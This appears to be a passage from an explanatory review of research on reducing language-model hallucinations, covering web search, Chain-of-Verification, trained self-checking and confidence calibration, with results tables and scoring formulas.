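Average accuracy for Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 21.3% before this training, 16.7% after training on untagged answers and 32.9% after training on tagged ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 15.1%, 19.2% and 27.0%. The gains from training on tagged answers were much larger than those from prompting bigger models. The models' attention, a measure of which parts of the text influence the next token, was also more concentrated after training on tagged answers.

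However, Gemini wrote the two sets of training answers separately, and it is usually more accurate when it uses tags. The tagged set may therefore have contained more correct solutions, which would help regardless of format. The five tests again consisted of altered puzzles, mathematics and long reasoning problems. They show that small models can learn to refer back to the question, but they don't measure how often such models make false claims about the world.

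### Giving the model access to evidence

Even when a model carefully marks the question or names a source, it has only the question and its own memory to work from, so Zhao and colleagues' limit on recall still applies unless the model can search.

Web search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. In Zhao's test without search, GPT-5 with reasoning answered 41.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little left to gain. The two figures come from different test runs, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points.

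Longer answers also improve with browsing. OpenAI tested five GPT-5-era models with browsing on, using biographies and questions about well-documented topics, and found hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7%. With browsing off, rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7% across a slightly larger group of models. The lowest rates without browsing were already close to 1%, so browsing mainly helped where a model's own knowledge was weak.

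Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because tests like these had become so easy that they no longer distinguished good models from very good ones. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns.

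Each question except those on programming comes with a grounded instruction of the kind this section is about. In the legal version, for example, every sentence that relies on an outside source must end with a citation. An automatic judge then takes up to five claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails in either of two cases:

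- The source doesn't exist, or the model has given some of its details wrongly.
- The source exists but doesn't fully support the claim.

Admissions of uncertainty don't count as failures. Citations are rare in programming, so there the judge instead checks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. A response fails if it contains even one.

The figures below are failure rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. Both models used reasoning.

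| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped most with research and medicine, where Claude's failure rate fell by about two-thirds. But with search on, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

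Both models date from late 2025. Among each company's models, the larger and newer ones failed less often, so current models would probably do better.

These rates are much higher than OpenAI's, partly because the questions are more obscure and partly because the scoring is stricter. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so the rate of non-factual answers could be considerably lower than the failure rate.

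The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, its verdicts matched the consensus of two postgraduate students 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and correctly described, and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support. Errors of that size could shift the rates by several points, but they don't explain why so many claims failed.

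### Why a real source may not support the claim

Search almost solves the problem of invented references. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a missing or misdescribed source from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Subtracting these from the total failure rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source which didn't fully support them:

| Model, research questions | Faulty source (%) | Real source, unsupported claim (%) |
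|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, search off | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2, search on | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0 | 22.6 |

GPT-5.2's improvement came almost entirely from better references. The model attached unsupported claims to real papers about as often with search as without it. These errors are harder to notice than an invented paper because a reader who only checks that the reference exists will miss them.

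Fan and colleagues give an example of a claim about SimpleQA. It cites the right paper, authors and date, but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas SimpleQA requires questions whose answers don't change over time. Most of the description is correct, and a model with only rough information about the benchmark could plausibly have produced the wrong detail.

Their explanation is that titles and authors' names appear across the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. A model can therefore learn that a paper exists without learning much of what it contains.

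That explains the errors without search. With search on, a model may find a paper but be unable to read it, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they retrieved. The model may then have to cite a source for every claim with only a title, a summary or a short extract to work from. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between them. If so, some of Claude's advantage comes from citing pages it could open, which is sensible but may give a less specialised answer.

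Search can go wrong before that stage too. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which reports tests on BBC news stories in six languages in February 2026, describes several such failures. The question may contain a false detail, such as the wrong name. The search may return a document that lacks the necessary fact, or one that states it in a language the model handles poorly. Telling the model to cite sources doesn't directly prevent any of these problems, although it may make the mistake easier to trace.

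It is also unclear how much the citation instruction itself helps, because Fan and colleagues attached it to every question in the three cited subjects and have no results for the same models without it. The instruction could make a model stick more closely to what it has read, but it could also lead the model to make precise, specialised claims that it would otherwise have left out. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations were especially common when models tried to give detailed claims with citations.

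When models cited sources, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but made little difference for Claude. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude failed on 44.7% to 46.2% of claims across its three settings. Both models made more claims and cited more sources as they reasoned longer, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

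In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models hallucinated more on the real items and declined to answer more often on the invented ones. A plausible reason is that a model has learned enough about an obscure paper for it to seem familiar, but not enough to give its author or reference number. Searching for such items would avoid many of these errors, but the model would first have to treat vague familiarity as a reason to search.

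Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. In the legal, research and medical conversations, failure rates rose in later turns, when the model's input included its earlier answers. GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers to research questions, and 34 of them reappeared later in the same conversations. With reasoning, 19 of 152 reappeared. A false reference can serve as a source for the next answer unless something prompts the model to check it.

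## Does making a model check its own draft help?

In self-verification, a model writes a draft, asks itself questions about it, and then revises or withdraws whatever fails the check. The check adds no new information, so the limit on recall that Zhao, Hooi and Ng proved still applies. But in long answers, models often misstate facts they would get right if asked directly, and the check can catch these errors.

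When a model checks its own draft, it removes many false statements but also some true ones. Checking seems to work better when the model answers its checking questions without seeing the draft. But the best-known results come from a base model, and later tests on instruction-tuned models have had conflicting results. Training one model to check itself halved its wrong answers with little loss of right ones, but another model lost almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

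### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known method is Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper that found no benefit from "Let's think step by step". They illustrate its four steps with ChatGPT and a request for politicians born in New York:

1. Draft an answer. ChatGPT's list began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. Plan the checks. The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
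3. Answer the questions. The model placed Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. Revise. The model reads the draft alongside the questions and answers, and writes a new list. This one began with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

ChatGPT wrongly listed Clinton as born in New York, although it could evidently have given her correct birthplace. The original request gave a city and asked for people born there, while the check gave a person and asked for her birthplace. The check is probably easier, because an article about a politician usually gives a birthplace.

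The researchers measured this gap with Llama 65B, a model from Meta, on the 56 list questions. Only about 17% of the names in its drafts were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. If the model lists Clinton under New York and then says she was born in Chicago, the draft entry is wrong and the verification answer is right. The second percentage is higher because the verification questions were easier, not because the model knew more when it answered them.

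The 70% figure also suggests that checking a list will remove most of the wrong names and a fair number of the right ones, which is what happened. A wrong name stays on the list only if the model mistakenly says the person was born in the city the user asked about, which should be rare. But a right name can be removed whenever the model gets the birthplace wrong, perhaps 30% of the time.

The form of the question matters too. ChatGPT correctly said that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Washington. But when asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes, then said in the same reply that he was born in a Washington hospital. On a harder set of lists, open questions gave a precision of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for yes-or-no questions.

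### Why the checker shouldn't see the draft

Language models predict text that fits what they have already read. A false claim in the draft therefore makes the same false claim more likely in the check. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions of CoVe that deal with this problem to different degrees:

- Joint: the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt, with the draft still in view.
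- Two-step: the model writes the questions in one prompt and answers them all in another, which leaves out the draft.
- Factored: each question gets its own prompt, so the model can't see the draft or its answers to the other questions.
- Factor and revise: after the factored check, further prompts compare each answer with the draft and label the original fact consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent.

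They tested three of these on biographies and scored them with FActScore. Multiplying that score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of true and false facts in each biography:

| Method | FActScore | Facts | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

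Hiding the draft helped, but the explicit comparison helped more. Moving from the joint to the factored version raised the score by 2.9 points, though the biographies lost a few more true facts. Adding the comparison raised the score by another 7.7 points and restored most of the true facts the simpler versions had lost. Without a separate comparison, the model apparently discarded facts that its checks had not contradicted.

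On the list questions, hiding the draft in the two-step version cut the wrong names per answer from 0.98 to 0.68, while the right names barely changed (0.41 to 0.38). The factored version gave slightly more wrong names than the two-step version (0.79 per answer), but over 56 questions the difference is about six names.

Models also have trouble correcting obvious errors in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same error either as someone else's or as part of their own output. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

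The models in those tests could find the errors but mostly didn't start looking for them. At least some of the tests used mathematics, so the percentages may not carry over to questions about birthplaces. Still, the results suggest that CoVe also works because it makes the model check for errors. Its final prompt introduces the model's own verification answers as "From another source", which is false but may make the model more likely to depart from its draft.

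### What checking costs

With the two-step version, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, or from about 165 to 38 over all 56 questions. Right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38 per question, or from about 33 to 21 in total. That is a loss of more than a third of the right names, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. About 64% of the remaining names were still wrong.

Less correct information was lost on the other tasks. On the harder lists, the factored version cut the average number of wrong names from 4.05 to 1.52, while right names fell from 0.55 to 0.52. These counts don't quite match the precision reported for that version. In biographies, factor and revise removed between seven and eight false facts for every true one.

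Checking can replace a wrong answer with a right one as well as delete it. MultiSpanQA has questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. On this test, the factored version raised precision from 0.40 in the drafts to 0.50, and the share of the correct answers that the model found from 0.38 to 0.46.

Apart from a few ChatGPT examples, the paper doesn't show that checking helps an instruction-tuned model. The researchers tested CoVe on Llama 65B, a base model that they steered with worked examples rather than instructions. They included an instruction-tuned model, Llama 2 70B Chat, only as a baseline without CoVe. Such a model may have more to gain from checking, since Llama 2 Chat made more false claims than Llama 65B, but it may also be more likely to agree with whatever text it has just read.

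### Tests on instruction-tuned models

Nguyen and colleagues used CoVe as a baseline for their method of tagging the facts in a question. Over two models, five runs and three tasks, CoVe averaged 77.81% accuracy, compared with 85.18% for ordinary step-by-step prompting, and the gap was about seven points for each model. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it, scored lower still, at 76.03%.

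CoVe clearly failed on these tasks, which were arithmetic problems with the sentences reordered, puzzles about the order of seven objects, and questions about dates. But each question contained all the necessary facts, so the model didn't have to recall any that a check could then correct. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that models using the competing methods often overlooked details such as the word "yesterday". Splitting a problem into separate verification questions could make this worse, because a question about one step may leave out a condition stated elsewhere.

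Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, testing 11 correction methods, most of them on a range of models and seven datasets of about 100 questions each. CoVe scored higher than step-by-step prompting on six of the seven datasets. The gains were large in mathematics (79.3% compared with 72.6% on the MATH dataset) and programming (77.0% compared with 60.1%). On three of the other datasets, the two methods' scores were within about half a percentage point.

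The size of these gains is doubtful. On programming, step-by-step prompting did much worse than a plain prompt, which scored 72.7%, so most of CoVe's lead over step-by-step prompting there reflects a weak baseline. CoVe's largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 37.4% and step-by-step prompting scored 16.5%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Because step-by-step prompting scored below that, many of its answers were probably unusable for some reason other than a lack of knowledge, and a second pass might only have fixed their format.

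Tie and colleagues may also have tested the weakest version of CoVe, the joint version, in which the model can see its draft while checking it. They report one model call per question on MATH, which fits that version. CoVe used about 2,000 tokens per question on MATH, compared with about 800 for a plain prompt. DeepSeek-V3, which already scored near the top on every dataset, gained very little from any kind of extra checking.

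Neither comparison gives much evidence about false claims in long answers. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) is more relevant because it uses biographies and other long factual answers from five newer models, including GPT-5.2. Its own method also has the model check its draft, but makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting or replacing them. The model splits the draft into single claims, rates its confidence in each, and writes a series of less specific versions of those with low ratings. It might replace an exact birth date with the year.

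To compare methods fairly, they needed to measure how much information an answer keeps. They score a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of things the claim fits})}{\log(\text{number of things of that type})}$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of about 0.39, and "born in England" about 0.28. A model that changes "London" to "England" keeps roughly 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim would lose all of it.

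When the two methods kept the same amount of information, CoVe's answers contained a higher share of false claims for all five models on both sets of questions. The average gap was 15.6% for biographies and 20.6% for the other questions. This suggests that when a model is unsure of a fact, being less specific reduces false claims more than trying to work out the exact fact again. The comparison is only between the two methods, so it doesn't show that CoVe failed to improve on the drafts.

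### More suspicion or better judgment?

A check can find more errors simply because it makes the model more likely to flag any answer, true or false. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) gives enough detail to show this effect. Zhao and Zhang gave models ready-made answers, some of them false, and either asked directly whether each answer contained a hallucination or used a structured instruction. The structured instruction told the model to plan how to check the answer, carry out the plan, give a verdict and then revise.

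For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the structured instruction cut detected hallucinations on question answering by 72.5%, compared with 20.5% without it. But the share of false answers turned into acceptable ones only rose from 12.0% to 25.5%. In nearly half of the cases, the automatic judge no longer flagged the revised answer, but the answer didn't match the correct one closely enough to count as a success. Some of these revisions were probably vaguer or just worded differently, and others may have contained new errors that the judge missed.

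With DeepSeek-V3, the structured instruction barely changed how often the verdict was correct (70.3% to 70.5%). The model flagged more answers as wrong without getting better at telling right from wrong. The detection scores fit a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which implies that the share of wrong answers it caught rose from 49% to 74%, while the share of right answers it flagged rose from about 8% to about 33%. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved somewhat, from 59.3% to 66.5% correct verdicts, but its false alarms also rose sharply.

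Increased suspicion can still help if most of a model's answers are wrong, as with the lists of politicians, but it does more damage when most of them are right. Tie and colleagues tested CoVe with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult datasets and found that it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and changed 7.5% of right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, checking raises accuracy only if fewer than about 84% of the answers were right before it.

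### Training a model to check itself

Instead of asking for a check each time, developers can train a model to do one as a matter of course. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, did this with eight small instruction-tuned models, using a method called VeriFY. The trained model writes out a fixed sequence of stages, called a trace, before its final reply. One training example asks who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared:

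1. The model gives an initial answer, Dwight D. Eisenhower.
2. It asks which US leader held office in the year the comic strip first appeared.
3. It answers that question with Harry S. Truman.
4. It answers the original question again, taking the check into account, and says Truman.
5. It compares the two answers and finds them inconsistent.
6. It tells the user that it doesn't know enough to answer.

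Truman is correct. CoVe would probably have put him in the final answer, but VeriFY treats the disagreement as a sign that the model can't answer reliably. This is cautious, but it discards some correct answers that the check has just recovered.

The researchers used the model they planned to train to write all the answers in its training traces, and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the verification questions and compare the answers. As in the better versions of CoVe, the model answered each verification question without seeing its initial answer. After training, however, it writes the whole trace at once and can see its initial answer while checking it. The researchers kept only traces in which the check accepted a correct initial answer or rejected a wrong one, so the model was never trained on a check that reached the wrong verdict.

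Training on these traces carries an obvious risk. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every part of an example more likely, including "Eisenhower". Altinisik and colleagues therefore left false answers out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. They call this loss masking. In its simplest form, the loss for a question $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t \in s_j} \log p(t \mid x,\ \text{earlier text})$$

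Here $s_j$ is stage $j$ of the trace, $t$ is a token in that stage, and $H_j$ is 1 if the stage contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The model still reads "Eisenhower" while it learns to write the later stages, but training does not reward it for producing the name. Span masking is stricter and leaves out everything up to and including the last false answer. The two forms are identical in the Peanuts example because only the initial answer is false. If the verification answer were also false, span masking would leave out the verification question too.

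The researchers trained the models on questions from TriviaQA and tested them on other TriviaQA questions. They compared VeriFY with two simpler methods. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency needs no training. The model answers several more times and keeps its first answer only if at least half of the other answers agree with it. The VeriFY figures below are for the method with span masking, and all figures are percentages.

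| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 87.5 |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 86.4 |
| | Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 90.4 |
| | VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 91.5 |
| | Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 20.3 | 88.5 |
| | Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 | 83.2 |
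| | VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 91.0 |

VeriFY worked much better on Gemma than on Llama. It cut Gemma's wrong answers by 12.0 percentage points and its right answers by 2.3, or about five wrong answers avoided for each right one lost. It cut Llama's wrong answers by 5.1 points and its right answers by 4.1, which is close to one for one. With the simpler masking, Llama did slightly worse, answering 10.1% of questions wrong and 75.0% right. Llama may have benefited less because it already declined 5.3% of the questions before training, which could have left it fewer easy errors to avoid.

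Hallucination F1 is the researchers' own measure of this trade-off. It combines precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, with a kind of recall, the share of questions known to the model that it is still willing to answer:

$$P = \frac{C}{C+X} \qquad R = \frac{C}{C+R^-} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$C$ is the number of right answers, $X$ the number of wrong ones, and $R^-$ the number of questions that the original model answered correctly but the altered model declined. For Llama with VeriFY, precision is 75.8/85.5 = 88.7% and recall is 75.8/81.1 = 93.5%, so F1 is 91.0.

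Altinisik and colleagues don't give an F1 for the original models. The table's figures for these models use an $R^-$ of zero and a recall of 100%, because an unaltered model can't decline anything that it used to answer. By this calculation, VeriFY raised Gemma's F1 by 3.7 points but lowered Llama's by half a point. F1 gives unnecessary refusals and wrong answers similar weight, so someone who minds false answers much more would still prefer the trained Llama.

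With Gemma, self-consistency performed almost as well as VeriFY and needed no training, though it requires generating several extra answers to every question. It made Llama decline to answer far too often.

The trained behavior carried over to other questions, but with a larger loss of right answers. On questions from Google searches, Gemma's wrong answers fell from 43.2% to 26.7% and its right ones from 49.7% to 44.0%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, Llama's wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 28.9% and its right ones from 32.2% to 28.1%. Llama attempted fewer answers after training, but those it gave were no more reliable, with about half right both before and after.

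A model also seems to need traces that reflect its own mistakes. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on traces from Qwen 2.5 7B, it almost stopped declining to answer. It correctly declined 1.3% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 10.8% after training on its own traces. This fits the evidence that training a model on claims it can't recall teaches it to assert things it doesn't know.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that models have to learn this behaviour in training and that prompting can't replace it. Their evidence is weak. Their prompts put an unrelated question and answer before the real question to disturb the model, and never asked it to check anything. They also didn't compare VeriFY with CoVe. It's unclear whether a well-written instruction to go through the same stages would achieve much of the same effect.

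### Checks that look things up

A check needs outside evidence to catch an error that the model makes consistently. If a model consistently gives New York as Bloomberg's birthplace, it will repeat the error when it checks its draft from memory, so neither CoVe nor VeriFY will catch it.

CoVe's results hint that a model's memory is least useful for checking very rare facts. With factor and revise, Llama 65B scored 71.4 on biographies, compared with 61.6 for PerplexityAI, a commercial system that searches for documents before answering. But PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

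A method called RARR checks a finished draft by searching for evidence about it, then revises the draft to fit that evidence. In Tie and colleagues' test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RARR corrected 47.1% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong, compared with 40.8% and 7.5% for CoVe. The advantage in corrections came entirely from algebra problems, where RARR fixed 49.3% of errors and CoVe fixed 36.0%. On HotpotQA, RARR fixed 51.3% and CoVe fixed 52.1%.

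RARR's advantage over CoVe on HotpotQA was that it made fewer right answers wrong, 4.5% instead of 6.7%. A model checking its answer against a document has less reason to change a correct one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 88.3% of these questions right with a plain prompt. If the same rates applied to all of its answers, CoVe would raise that by only 0.2 points and RARR by about 2 points.

Across all the models, searching didn't consistently produce better scores on HotpotQA:

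| Method | Outside tools | Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No | 80.8 |
| CoVe | No | 83.0 |
| Self-Refine | No | 85.5 |
| Reflexion, tools removed | No | 69.5 |
| Reflexion | Yes | 88.0 |
| RARR | Yes | 85.5 |
| RATT | Yes | 79.6 |

Reflexion, in which a model reviews its attempt and tries again, gives the most direct comparison because Tie and colleagues ran it with and without tools and found a gap of 18.5 points. But its designers built it around tools, and without them the weaker models kept repeating wrong answers. The gap therefore exaggerates how much search helps a method that can work without it.

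HotpotQA may also have required little recall from memory in this experiment. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8% on it here, but only 32.2% when Altinisik and colleagues asked the model such questions without documents. The difference is most likely because Tie and colleagues supplied the passages that come with the dataset. If so, every method already had the evidence, and searching for more couldn't help much.

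Goren and colleagues provide better evidence of how well a checker works with retrieval, although they used theirs to score answers, not to revise them. Their checker used GPT-OSS-120B to search Wikipedia for support for one claim at a time. On 500 hand-labelled claims, it had 92.2% precision and 90.5% recall. The same model was among the least reliable of the five models at writing biographies from memory. But the checker also marks a claim as unsupported when it finds no evidence either way, so using it to revise drafts would remove true statements that Wikipedia does not cover.

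## Do instructions make a model less confident when it is wrong?

When checks miss an error, a reader has only the model's confidence to judge the answer by. The model would do less damage if it gave its wrong answer a low confidence percentage, or said "I don't know" instead.

Step-by-step instructions improve a model's accuracy more than they improve its confidence estimates. Models trained to reason state confidence percentages that match their accuracy better than ordinary models do. But prompting an ordinary model to reason doesn't seem to have this effect, and it can make the model's internal probabilities a worse guide to which answers are wrong. Giving a model the option to decline can make it decline far more often, but telling it how sure it must be before answering often changes very little.

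### Three measures of calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of them. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

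$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence in } b - \text{accuracy in } b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score works on single answers. It takes the difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then squares it and averages over all the answers:

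$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", ignores the size of the percentages and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

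A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

An instruction can make a model more accurate but also more overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right. With a new instruction, it gets 76 right at 98% confidence, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows from 20 points to 22.

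| | Right | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| After | 76 | 98% | 0.22 | 0.231 | 0.5 |

Accuracy rises by six points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 points to 22. The Brier score still improves, because having six fewer wrong answers outweighs the higher confidence in the 24 that remain. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model gives every answer the same confidence.

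A model can have a low ECE without being less confident when it is wrong. If the model in this example gave every answer 76% confidence, its ECE would fall to zero, but a reader couldn't use its confidence to tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

Training can make a model more confident in its right and wrong answers alike, with little effect on how well its confidence separates the two. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared the published training stages of four small open models on multiple-choice questions. Preference training raised their average overconfidence by 9.3 points, while accuracy barely changed. But once Moon rescaled each model's probabilities by a single factor, calibration error was about the same before and after preference training, and AUROC differed by less than 0.02.

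### Reasoning and stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reasoning helps. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked out an answer, assessed how sure it was, and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The models answered six sets of 1,000 questions, two on facts and four multiple-choice. In 33 of the 36 pairings of model and question set, the reasoning model did better on all three measures.

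These are the results on TriviaQA for two of the families:

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 71.8 | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 72.7 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 | No | 81.4 | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 | Yes | 82.4 | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.777 |

Accuracy was nearly the same within each pair, so the reasoning models weren't better calibrated just because they answered more questions correctly. On the other set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 but still better calibrated. Much of the difference in calibration came from how the models used the confidence scale. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers one of the top two confidence levels, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely across the scale, though it rarely reported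 confidence below 55%.

The count of 33 probably needs correcting, because two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, have scores identical to three decimal places throughout the main results. This looks like a copying error. Leaving out either model gives 27 of 30, so the conclusion still holds. But Qwen3 is the only model the paper tests with thinking both on and off, and its scores with thinking on may be QwQ's.

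Someone writing a prompt can't retrain the model, so the results for ordinary models matter more here. Yoon and colleagues stopped each model at successive points in its reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they went on, but the ordinary models' confidence didn't improve consistently. On one question set, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning.

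Showing the ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning did help. All three models tested this way improved on every measure, on both sets of factual questions, while accuracy changed by at most three points. GLM-4 improved the most. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

Those examples seem to help because the model considers other answers. In one case, R1-Distill-Qwen had settled on the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. Its confidence dropped when it brought up Pericles as an alternative and recovered when it ruled him out. Removing such alternatives from the model's reasoning raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised it only to 0.063. Making the model continue by adding "Wait" didn't reliably help.

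### Evidence that reasoning hides errors

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested step-by-step prompts directly and got a less encouraging result. Their first experiment used multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, prompting Llama-3.1-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6% but lowered its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76. Those accuracies are surprisingly high for such a small model. On a set of science questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 67.4% to 87.9% accuracy, but its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. This second model had tended to give its wrong answers lower probabilities, but when prompted to reason, it gave them probabilities about as high as its correct ones.

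Hallucination detectors often rely on signals like these. When Cheng and colleagues asked a model when the Earth is closest to the Sun, it answered "during the summer" with and without step-by-step reasoning. The right answer is early January. A detector gave the bare answer a high hallucination score but the reasoned version an average one. Detectors that read the model's internal state, or ask the model how certain it is, lost more accuracy with step-by-step reasoning than those that compare several separate answers to the same question.

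Some of this loss is to be expected if reasoning works. Reasoning probably corrects the errors the model was unsure about, which are also the easiest to detect, and leaves those it was more confident about. On MMLU, Llama's wrong answers fell from 19.2% to 8.4%, so a reader would see fewer than half as many errors, though each would be harder to spot.

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to trace overconfidence to particular phrases. They ran nine models on five multiple-choice datasets, added "So, the answer is" to the end of the reasoning, and recorded the probability of the chosen option. All nine models were overconfident. A regression showed that many of the phrases associated with high confidence were expressions of doubt, such as "perhaps", "hmm" and "wait".

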